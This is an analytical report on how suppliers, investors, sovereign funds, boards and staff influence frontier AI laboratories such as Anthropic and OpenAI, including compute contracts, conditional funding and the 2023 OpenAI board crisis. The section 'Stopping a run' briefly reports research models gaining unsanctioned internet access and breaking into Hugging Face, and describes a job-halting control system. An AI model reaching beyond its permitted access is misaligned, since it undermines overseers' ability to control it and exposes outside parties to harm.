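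SpaceX's May 2026 contract with Anthropic was much looser. According to SpaceX's prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the total for the full term, but the notice period meant that Anthropic was firmly committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time once the full fee applied. The monthly payments had reportedly grown to about $3.1 billion by November. If the notice period is still the same, SpaceX could take back a very large amount of compute within three months, and Anthropic could stop paying for it just as quickly.

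### Broadcom's notes and what a breach would do

Anthropic has agreed to lease tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google develops with Broadcom, for $125.2 billion over five years. *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, says that Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of this, about a third. Anthropic can pay that part of the rent with notes, which are promises to pay later. The agreement allows Anthropic to use the notes only for the rent, so Broadcom never hands over any cash.

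Rijo found that a note normally carries 9% interest a year, but 13% if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a Breach Period. This presumably means a time when Anthropic is failing to meet its obligations. The interest is capitalised every quarter, so Broadcom adds it to the debt and then charges interest on the larger amount. At an annual rate *r*, $1 billion grows after *n* quarters to $1 billion × (1 + *r*/4)^*n*. Five years is 20 quarters, which gives

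- at 9%, 1.0225^20 ≈ 1.56, or $1.56 billion
- at 13%, 1.0325^20 ≈ 1.90, or $1.90 billion.

Anthropic wouldn't draw all $42 billion on one day, though. If it issued $2.1 billion of notes at the end of each quarter for five years, it would then owe about $52.3 billion at 9% interest, or $57.9 billion at 13%. Even if it were in breach the whole time, the higher rate would therefore cost it about $5.6 billion, which is less than it spends on compute in a quarter.

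The lease itself is more dangerous. Anthropic's prospectus warns that some defaults could make a substantial portion of the lease payments due immediately, and could also limit its ability to pay them with notes. If half of the $125.2 billion fell due at once, Anthropic would owe $62.6 billion. It could have paid this at the end of September, when it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its listing has since raised much more. A company with less cash would have to ask Broadcom for more time, and Broadcom could ask for something in return.

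The warning covers "performance" defaults as well as missed payments, so Anthropic might breach the lease while it still had plenty of money. Broadcom would not gain control automatically, whereas a lender can under a contract for contingent control. But Broadcom already has some security, because Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit in April 2026 and may have to add more. The notes can also convert into Anthropic shares. Broadcom can bring in another company to provide the financing, so Anthropic might end up negotiating with a creditor that had no chip business to protect.

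Broadcom could also lose a great deal if Anthropic stopped paying for the chips it leases and nobody else wanted them. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's equipment and lease it to Anthropic. Broadcom is supporting the equipment's resale value, up to the amount of the loans that get repaid first.

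### What OpenAI has promised

OpenAI has no public prospectus, so its compute commitments are known mostly from announcements and press reports. The largest are roughly these.

| Supplier | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion over about five years, reported in September 2025 |
| Microsoft | A further $250 billion of Azure services, announced in October 2025 |
| Amazon | $38 billion over seven years, announced in November 2025, and $100 billion more over eight years, announced in February 2026 |
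| CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company | Up to $22.4 billion, announced by September 2025 |
| Cerebras | $20 billion |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of custom chips, announced in October 2025 |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips |

James, writing for the news site Tom's Hardware, gives the same AMD figure and reports that AMD expected to deliver the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026. OpenAI also uses Nvidia's chips through several cloud companies.

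The amounts OpenAI has announced in dollars add up to about $730 billion, somewhat less than Anthropic's total, but the two aren't really comparable. Anthropic's figure comes from a filing, and the company can be sued if that filing misleads investors. OpenAI's announcements don't show how much it must pay if it uses less computing power than planned, or which parts of the deals it can cancel.

Sam Altman said in November 2025 that OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By February 2026, according to CNBC, OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods, but the gap suggests that OpenAI could still postpone or drop much of the larger plan. Anthropic already has contracts for $451.6 billion by the end of 2030.

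### Can suppliers dictate terms?

Suppliers have the most power when a laboratory urgently needs chips. Amodei said in May 2026 that Anthropic had planned for tenfold annual growth, but that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter. According to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), this left it with "difficulties with compute", and it had to limit how much customers could use its models. It then leased all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. SpaceX's Elon Musk, whose own laboratory competed with Anthropic, used to call the company "Misanthropic". Anthropic might well have preferred another supplier, but few others had a data centre that size ready within a month.

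Switching between types of chip is also difficult. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips need different software, and engineers have to tune a model for each. Anthropic uses all three, and in September 2025 it published an account of three bugs that had made Claude's answers worse. In one, badly configured TPU servers sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Another came from a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the TPUs. Anthropic can move work between suppliers more easily than a laboratory that has used only one kind of chip, but supporting all three takes extra engineering and occasionally causes failures.

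Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX supply computing power to the laboratories but also build competing models, so each has to divide its chips between its own researchers and a rival's. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's roles as supplier and lender also create "potential conflicts of interest" that might affect Anthropic's access to compute, even though Broadcom doesn't sell a competing chatbot.

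Anthropic has tried to protect itself by buying from many companies. Its minimum commitment to Google is less than 14% of the $895.4 billion total, and its minimums with all three big cloud companies come to 31%. But these percentages understate its dependence on Google's technology. The chips in the $125.2 billion Broadcom lease are also TPUs, and Google may supply a further $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU compute between 2028 and 2031, which Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. A flaw or delay in a new generation of TPUs could therefore affect several contracts at once.

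Suppliers also depend on the laboratories. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon equals about 19% of Amazon's cloud backlog, the work customers have contracted for but not yet received. Microsoft said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion backlog. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated that Broadcom would earn $42 billion in AI revenue from Anthropic in 2027, according to James. Broadcom has since forecast about $115 billion in AI chip revenue for that financial year. If both estimates are about right, Anthropic will provide more than a third of that revenue.

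AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to about a tenth of AMD's stock for a nominal price, in stages as OpenAI deployed AMD chips and the share price rose. AMD wouldn't have needed to do this if it could have dictated terms to OpenAI.

Amazon and Google have a further reason for restraint because they own shares in Anthropic. Each stake was worth roughly $200 billion when Anthropic listed. If Amazon cut off Anthropic's compute and Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, Amazon's stake would lose about $20 billion in value, which is nearly two years' worth of the minimum payments. Amazon would probably lose those payments too. Broadcom has only about $1 billion of stock, from the November sale, so it has much less to lose as a shareholder, though it has more to lose as a seller.

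When chips are scarce, suppliers can get long commitments, high prices and severe penalties for default. There is much less evidence that they can tell a laboratory what to research or when to release its work, so the claim that suppliers can dictate terms is too strong. Once a laboratory has a long contract, a supplier usually has to wait for a breach, or for the laboratory to need more chips, before it can impose a new condition, although fast-growing laboratories need more chips quite often.

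### Has anyone withheld compute to change a laboratory's conduct?

No supplier is publicly known to have withheld capacity from a frontier laboratory to change its conduct. The closest case is a post Musk wrote on X after leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic. He said that he had spent time with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed, but that SpaceX could take its chips back if Anthropic's AI did things "that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

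The harm condition was not in the companies' press release, and Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the contract included it. Its absence may not matter much, because the terms in SpaceX's prospectus let Musk end the deal on 90 days' notice without showing that anything had gone wrong. A harm clause would mainly help him if it let him act faster.

Using either right would cost SpaceX about $37 billion a year in revenue at November's reported rate, unless it found another tenant. Renting out compute brings in more than half of its revenue. Musk might still do it. He has spent years and considerable money suing OpenAI over how it should be run, and he controls SpaceX too firmly for other shareholders to stop him.

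Cloud companies have cut off other customers over their conduct. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon stopped hosting the social network Parler because it thought Parler wasn't removing enough violent content. Parler was offline for about a month. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled some cloud and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported that Israeli military intelligence was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Both customers were far less valuable to their suppliers than Anthropic is to Amazon, but the cases show that a large cloud company will sometimes enforce its acceptable-use rules.

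In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude while OpenAI was trying to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. This is an example of a supplier rationing scarce capacity to a rival's disadvantage rather than disciplining a laboratory, because Windsurf didn't train frontier models and Anthropic was reacting to Windsurf's likely new owner.

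Ordinary shortages have been much more common than punishment. In October 2024, The New York Times reported that some OpenAI staff had complained that Microsoft didn't give them enough compute. OpenAI responded by finding other suppliers, and Microsoft agreed to let it use Oracle's data centres. This is weak evidence that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it shows why exclusivity was so valuable while it lasted.

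Suppliers may have influence even though no case is public. A private threat might work without anyone outside hearing of it, and a laboratory that expects objections may quietly drop a plan. Large parts of Anthropic's contracts are redacted, including the price of each group of chips, so outsiders can't tell whether a supplier has offered better terms in return for a concession.

### Dividing compute inside a laboratory

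Managers can take compute away from a researcher without needing a contract. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for research and development in the first half of 2026, compared with $2.4 billion for serving customers. Managers had to divide the research compute among competing teams. They can also move chips from research to products when customers run into usage limits.

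The best-known dispute of this kind involved OpenAI's Superalignment team. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the team, over the next four years, 20% of the compute the company had already secured.

The promise was smaller than it sounds because OpenAI kept buying compute. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI's capacity had grown from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If OpenAI had secured 0.2 gigawatts when it made the promise, its capacity in 2025 was more than nine times that amount.

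| Year | OpenAI's capacity | The team's share if it had a fixed 0.04 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 20% |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 7% |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 2% |

The promise could also have meant a fixed total of computing over the four years, which might have given the team even less at any one time. OpenAI did not publish a method for calculating the amount.

According to about half a dozen people who spoke to Fortune in May 2024, the team never received anything close to 20%, and OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for GPUs. Leike and Sutskever left that month, and OpenAI broke up the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

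The sources were anonymous and may have sympathised with the team, but Leike's statement supports their account of the shortage. GPUs were scarce throughout the industry, and other researchers at OpenAI surely had requests refused too. Still, OpenAI had made this team a public promise so that its work wouldn't compete with more profitable uses. When managers refused its requests, the team had no contract to enforce and no outside body to appeal to. Sutskever was on the non-profit's board when OpenAI made the promise, but he left it after the failed attempt to dismiss Altman in November 2023.

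A firmer promise would need to specify whether the share applies to current or future compute, how to measure it, who checks it, and what the penalty is for missing the target. OpenAI makes enforceable promises of this kind to its cloud suppliers but did not make one to its safety researchers.

### Stopping a run

Managers can also stop research that is already under way. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes a central system that can stop the model output of a job, such as a training run or a test, within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access, and requires a model to pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before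 release.

A system that lets managers stop individual computing jobs is a much faster means of control than any supplier's right to end a contract. A researcher who disagrees with a halt can argue about it afterwards, but can't keep the model running in the meantime. The system probably also makes managers more willing to order a halt, because they don't have to shut down a whole group of machines.

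If a laboratory paused research and development for eleven days, it would still have to pay for the minimum computing capacity it had committed to buy, though it might use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Eleven days of compute for research and development cost about $590 million at Anthropic's average rate in the first half of 2026. Managers with a large bill may be reluctant to halt a promising run, even if no supplier asks them to continue.

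The 35 seconds also start only when somebody gives the order to halt. Staff had seen warning signs before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that summer, but let the tests continue. A halt system would have helped only if someone had understood what the models were doing and been willing to interrupt the tests.

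## Conditional investment and sovereign funds

SoftBank agreed in March 2025 to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but only $20 billion if OpenAI failed to restructure by about the end of the year. The agreement gave SoftBank no vote on the restructuring. OpenAI could have kept its old structure and given up the other $20 billion.

An investor that attaches a condition to a tranche (an instalment of promised money) can influence a laboratory's decision without having a vote on it, because the laboratory needs the payment. The harder the money is to replace, the stronger this influence is.

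If other investors had supplied the missing $20 billion at a valuation 10% lower, OpenAI's existing owners would have had to give up a slightly larger stake. At SoftBank's valuation of $260 billion, $20 billion buys about 7.1% of OpenAI. At $234 billion, it buys about 7.9%. The extra stake is less than 1% of the company and worth about $2 billion. If nobody else had invested, OpenAI would have had $20 billion less for research and chips.

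### SoftBank's deadline

SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) sets out two payments. The first, of $10 billion, was due in April 2025. The second, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI changed how it divided its profits among investors, staff and the non-profit (a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall"), and $10 billion if it did not. In some circumstances OpenAI had until early 2026 to make the change.

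OpenAI completed its restructuring in October, and SoftBank paid the final $22.5 billion of its investment on 26 December. Other investors contributed $11 billion, $1 billion more than planned, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). SoftBank then owned about 11% of OpenAI.

This is the clearest public case of a laboratory doing what a funding condition required, but OpenAI had already proposed a restructuring in December 2024, three months before its agreement with SoftBank. Investors in OpenAI's October 2024 round had also reportedly secured the right to turn their $6.6 billion into debt if the company didn't convert within two years. SoftBank's condition probably affected the timing of the restructuring more than the decision to restructure.

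The published condition on SoftBank's investment also concerned money rather than control. OpenAI could still give SoftBank the new division of profits after deciding in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control of the company. Verdict, citing The Information, reports that SoftBank's board approved the final instalment on condition that the restructuring would allow an eventual stock market listing. SoftBank paid even though the non-profit appoints the whole board, an arrangement that is unusual for a listed company.

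SoftBank's next investment had no comparable condition requiring OpenAI to change. SoftBank's *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026) announced another $30 billion, to be paid in three equal tranches on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October 2026, subject to customary closing conditions. Payment in tranches mainly exposed OpenAI to the risk that SoftBank might run short of money. SoftBank borrowed the entire $10 billion it paid in July, according to its *Execution of Follow-on Investment (Second Tranche) in OpenAI* (2026).

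### Nvidia and Amazon at OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed" (NVIDIA, 2025). OpenAI would install at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, so it would receive about $10 billion for each gigawatt. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had recently estimated that his company's products made up about $35 billion of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. On those figures, Nvidia would have handed back nearly 30% of what OpenAI spent on its equipment in exchange for shares.

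An arrangement like this rewards a laboratory for choosing one supplier's chips, but it didn't make OpenAI buy only from Nvidia. Within a month OpenAI had also announced large deals with AMD and Broadcom.

Nvidia had signed only a letter of intent, which normally doesn't oblige either side to complete the deal. In February 2026 it committed $30 billion to OpenAI's new funding round, according to Parameter's *Amazon.com Inc. (AMZN) stock leads $110B OpenAI funding round with $50B commitment*. The following month Huang said the full $100 billion investment probably wouldn't happen, because OpenAI was preparing to go public. The first gigawatt wasn't due until the second half of 2026, so Nvidia promised the $30 billion before OpenAI could have met the original condition.

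Amazon committed $50 billion to OpenAI in the same round, starting with $15 billion. OpenAI and Amazon said the other $35 billion would follow "when certain conditions are met". GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* reports that either a stock market listing or a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon redacted, would oblige Amazon to buy the remaining shares. The commitment expires at the end of 2028.

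OpenAI's *Equity Commitment* (2026) binds Amazon as well as OpenAI. Amazon guarantees the purchase by its investment subsidiary, so it can't refuse to pay just because it dislikes OpenAI's latest model. The first condition is redacted, so outsiders can't judge its effect on research. A milestone for the number of Amazon chips in use would have very different consequences from one for what a model can do.

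Under the listing condition, Amazon doesn't have to pay until after OpenAI files a public prospectus. OpenAI therefore delayed the $35 billion when it postponed its listing to 2027, unless it had already met the undisclosed milestone. This suggests that Amazon's money did not determine the date, but the evidence is weak because OpenAI still has until the end of 2028.

OpenAI may not be in a hurry to collect the $35 billion that Amazon has promised. According to Amazon's filing, Amazon would pay the February price per share even after a listing. The February round valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the new money and about $840 billion after it. At the $1.25 trillion valuation that OpenAI was seeking late in the year, Amazon would get roughly $52 billion of stock for its $35 billion. A promised tranche gives an investor much less influence over a laboratory that could sell the same shares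 to somebody else for more.

### Google, Amazon and AMD at Anthropic

In April 2026, Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic immediately and another $30 billion if the company met performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Amazon bought $5 billion of Anthropic stock that month and promised up to $20 billion more.

By October, Google's conditional money had fallen to $20 billion and Amazon's to $15 billion. The reductions total $15 billion, which is also how much previously committed money from cloud companies went into Anthropic's May funding round, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. Google and Amazon had therefore probably paid some of their later tranches early. It isn't public whether Anthropic had met the conditions or the investors had waived them.

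*Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) describes the remaining terms from the prospectus. Anthropic could request Google's $20 billion until December 2030. Access depended partly on conditions in compute agreements with third parties and partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic missed a revenue target, Google could defer the money tied to it. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out the targets.

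Anthropic reported that it had always exceeded the revenue targets, so they would matter mainly if its growth slowed, which is also when it would most need the money. Suppose the target is $60 billion, Anthropic expects revenue of $61 billion, and its safety researchers want an extra month to test a model. If the delay cost $2 billion in sales, Anthropic would miss the target and Google could defer, say, $10 billion of its investment.

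If Anthropic could borrow $10 billion for six months at 9%, the normal rate on Broadcom's notes, the deferral would cost it about $450 million in interest. A company with more than $100 billion in cash could easily afford that, but one that could not borrow might release the model on time, even though Google had never expressed a view about the testing.

Amazon's $15 billion becomes available in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity under the two companies' commercial agreements. This rewards Anthropic for building its work around Amazon's data centres. The size of each milestone is withheld from the exhibits, so outsiders can't tell how much the milestones would limit Anthropic's choice of chips.

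Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free notes, which can convert into about 1.84 billion shares. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) values those shares at $152.8 billion at the offer price. A 12% cap on Amazon's ownership limits how many of the notes can convert at once, but it does little to protect Anthropic from Amazon, because Amazon can waive the cap, though it has chosen not to.

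In July 2026, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock, with the purchases conditional on Anthropic's progress in receiving and using AMD chips. AMD had earlier offered OpenAI AMD's own stock as a reward for using its chips.

### How $12.5 billion became unconditional

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 let it collect some of this money without meeting the remaining conditions. Google used its full option to buy $10 billion of stock in the private sale alongside the public offering, which reduced its conditional commitment by the same amount. AMD's purchase of $2.5 billion likewise counted towards its commitment.

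| Investor | Conditional money before the listing | Bought at the listing | Conditional money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $20 billion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Amazon | $15 billion | None | $15 billion |
| AMD | $5 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Total | $40 billion | $12.5 billion | $27.5 billion |

Google can't defer money it has already paid. AMD's influence also declined. Zinner explains that Anthropic will receive nothing new for the first $2.5 billion worth of milestones because AMD's purchase has already covered them. If Anthropic's engineers spend longer testing AMD's chips before relying on them, that part of the money is no longer delayed. The supply agreement may still require Anthropic to take the chips.

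Nvidia bought $10 billion of stock in the same sale. Cape Fear Advisors links this to Nvidia's 2025 agreement to invest up to that amount, subject to closing conditions, but says the link is its own inference. If it is right, Nvidia's purchase also carried out an earlier commitment.

The remaining $27.5 billion of conditional money is less than a quarter of the roughly $117 billion that Anthropic kept from the offering and the private sale. Losing it would hurt, but Anthropic could pay its bills for some time without it. If its own revenue doesn't cover enough of its compute bills, however, Anthropic will have to raise more money, and the next investors can set new conditions.

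### What sovereign funds own

A sovereign fund invests a state's money, so a government may be able to use one to influence a laboratory. The table lists the main known investments by such funds and by two Saudi companies.

| Investor | Backing | Known investments |
|---|---|---|
| MGX | Abu Dhabi | OpenAI from October 2024, xAI from December 2024, Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Qatar Investment Authority | Qatar | xAI from December 2024, Anthropic from September 2025 |
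| GIC | Singapore | Anthropic from September 2025 |
| Humain | Owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund | $3 billion in xAI in early 2026 |
| Kingdom Holding | Controlled by the Saudi prince Alwaleed bin Talal, with about 17% owned by the Public Investment Fund | xAI from 2024 |

MGX has the broadest holdings, with stakes in all three. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and the technology company G42 founded it in 2024. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates, so MGX may well have aims other than financial returns.

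None of these investors is publicly known to have a director, a board observer or a veto at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion round in February 2026. In its announcement, GIC praised Anthropic's "visionary leadership team and technical depth" and mentioned no rights over the company.

The laboratories' voting rules give these investors little influence. At Anthropic, a fund holding 1% of the ordinary voting stock would have about 0.5% of the general vote. The OpenAI Foundation can choose OpenAI's directors without MGX's agreement, and Elon Musk can do the same at SpaceX, xAI's parent. Humain's $3 billion investment was about 0.25% of SpaceX's reported value of $1.25 trillion after it bought xAI.

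MGX has taken a more active role elsewhere. When investors took over most of TikTok's American business in January 2026, MGX got 15% of the new company, and an MGX executive joined its seven-member board. Because a sovereign fund can get a board seat at a politically sensitive American technology company, the absence of one at the laboratories is more informative.

Information rights are harder to check. Anthropic's filing includes an investors' rights agreement, and such agreements commonly entitle large private investors to regular financial reports. Investors learn much more from these reports about sales than about how a model works. The rights usually end when a company lists and has to publish its accounts.

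MGX is also connected to OpenAI through Stargate, a project to build data centres for OpenAI. TechInformed's *SoftBank closes $41B OpenAI investment as Stargate buildout expands* lists MGX, SoftBank, OpenAI and Oracle as the project's four initial equity funders. SoftBank took financial responsibility for the project and OpenAI took operational responsibility. G42 is building a one-gigawatt Stargate site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI and Oracle will operate. The Emirati government could interfere with that site far more easily than it could influence a shareholder vote in California, because the chips are on its territory.

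### What foreign-investment review restricts

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) is a group of federal agencies led by the Treasury. It can review any deal that gives a foreign investor control of an American business. Since 2020 it has also been able to review smaller investments in businesses that handle critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. A frontier laboratory may well qualify, for instance because users tell its chatbot about their health and finances.

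CFIUS can review even a small stake in such a business if the investor gets access to non-public technical information, a seat or observer on the board, or a role beyond voting its shares in decisions about the technology or data. Some deals require advance notice, such as a purchase of at least 25% of the votes by an investor in which a foreign government owns at least 49%. CFIUS can negotiate conditions, and the president can block a deal or order the investor to sell.

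CFIUS rules don't limit how much a sovereign fund can invest. A fund that takes a small stake and sees only financial results generally avoids review, while one that asks for a board observer may face months of questions. Sovereign funds may therefore lack board seats as much because they want to avoid CFIUS review as because the laboratories are determined to stay independent.

A February 2025 US presidential memorandum also promised faster reviews for investors from allied and partner countries, on condition that they avoid close ties with adversaries such as China. The condition gives Washington some influence over the funds, separate from any influence the funds have over the laboratories.

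### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic was once more reluctant than its rivals to take money from the Gulf. In 2024, while the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its stake in Anthropic, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers because of national security. The largest buyer, a company linked to Mubadala, spent about $500 million on non-voting shares.

In July 2025, WIRED published a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's staff that the company would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He expected the money to enrich dictators and said he wasn't thrilled about it, but he thought the region had $100 billion or more to invest and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without some of it. He wrote that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

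He based his argument on the difference between capital and control. He had opposed building large training clusters in the Gulf because an authoritarian government could use control over the AI supply chain to gain military power or pressure democracies. A shareholder without special rights can't switch off a data centre or copy a model, so he wanted a purely financial investment that gave the funds no such leverage.

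Critics of this position answer that the expectation of future money also gives a fund influence. A fund that has invested $1 billion may be willing to invest $5 billion next year, and a laboratory that hopes for the $5 billion has a reason not to offend the fund, even if no contract mentions further investment. CFIUS can't do much about this influence because it reviews only transactions.

Amodei conceded much of this in the same memo. He wrote that the implicit promise of investing in later rounds could give the funds some "soft power", and worried that the largest sums might come with requests he didn't want to grant. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing if the funds made them. This policy is sensible, but much easier to adopt before a company depends on the money than during a funding crisis.

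Anthropic accepted Gulf investment soon afterwards. The Qatar Investment Authority joined its $13 billion round in September 2025, and MGX helped lead the round in February 2026. There is no public evidence that either fund asked Anthropic to change its research, its releases or its position on data centres in the Gulf. The influence the critics describe might leave no evidence, though, because a company can avoid a subject without being asked.

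Anthropic's listing probably reduced this influence, since a company that has just raised $117 billion can risk disappointing one fund. That could easily reverse. If public investors lost interest in AI while Anthropic still had compute bills to pay, a Gulf fund offering $20 billion would have far more influence than MGX has today, even if its shares carried no votes.

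## What researchers can do against owners and boards

Most researchers at frontier laboratories have no veto and very few votes, so their power comes mainly from being able to leave. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together, and the board reinstated the chief executive, Sam Altman, within five days of dismissing him.

### Five days in November 2023

The board of OpenAI's non-profit had six members at the time. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever worked at the company, while Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley did not. Any four members could dismiss the chief executive, and investors had no vote. OpenAI had advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", and Microsoft's approval rights didn't cover the choice of chief executive.

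The case against Altman came largely from two senior colleagues, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and chief technology officer Mira Murati. Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from October 2025 testimony for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said that the outside directors had asked him for evidence and that he sent them a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. He sent the memo by disappearing email and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions. He hadn't checked several of Murati's accounts with the people they concerned, and he testified that he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is.

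On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, removed Brockman from the board and made Murati interim chief executive. They said in a public statement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Brockman resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, who later succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist.

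*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports, from documents shown in court, that by Saturday investors were pressing for Altman's return and Satya Nadella had told Microsoft's lawyers to draw up papers for a new company for OpenAI's departing staff. The directors also considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic. Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially expressed "excitement" (Drew, *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*), but the companies did not merge.

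OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. A charity set up to make AI safe could reasonably prefer having no company to having a dangerous one. But if OpenAI had collapsed that week, most of its researchers would probably have continued the same work at Microsoft.

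Talks with Altman failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

On Monday, OpenAI's staff published a letter threatening to join Altman and Brockman at Microsoft unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. They said Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone. Murati and Sutskever, the two people who had supplied the board's evidence, both signed, and Sutskever publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. In the end, 738 of about 770 employees (96%) signed.

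The two sides settled late on Tuesday. Altman returned as chief executive but not as a director. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined. Altman also accepted an outside investigation. In March 2024 the law firm WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He rejoined the board that month.

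Many employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value in a sale earlier that year. The purchase was in serious doubt while Altman was out, and went ahead after he returned. Sutskever testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his own equity.

### Staff, investors or Altman?

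The staff appeared to prevail in the OpenAI crisis, even though the directors had the legal right to ignore them and nobody could vote the directors out. Taylor testified that the outgoing board formally appointed the new one. But the board couldn't make anyone work for the leaders it chose, and without its researchers OpenAI would have been left with some models and a large cloud contract.

The testimony also supports the view that investors won. Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "significantly increased the credibility" of the staff's threats and gave Altman more leverage. Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026) places the reinstatement after that offer. Nadella, who had objected to some of the proposed directors, testified that he had mostly suggested business leaders because he didn't think safety was the problem.

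But Nadella was also trying to limit his own losses. He wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News, and he feared that OpenAI's staff would leave together. The other investors could only complain, lobby and threaten to sue.

Altman may have gained the most. The staff and the investors both wanted him back, and he negotiated with the board while Microsoft held a job open for him. Sutskever's precautions with the memo suggest that Altman already had considerable influence over the board. But Altman lost his seat for nearly four months, and Summers joined the board despite Microsoft's doubts about him. Altman would have had much less bargaining power if only a few dozen colleagues had been willing to follow him.

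Each employee's best choice depended on what the others did, as in a bank run. An employee who quit alone would lose a job and unvested shares without changing anything, but one who stayed while nearly everyone else quit would own shares in a company with almost no staff. Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving first, and each new signature made staying look worse.

*Business Insider* reported in December 2023 that many employees had never wanted to work for Microsoft, and that some longtime staff had phoned colleagues to urge them to sign. The threat to leave may therefore have been partly a bluff. The board couldn't safely test it, because losing even a third of the staff would have badly damaged the company.

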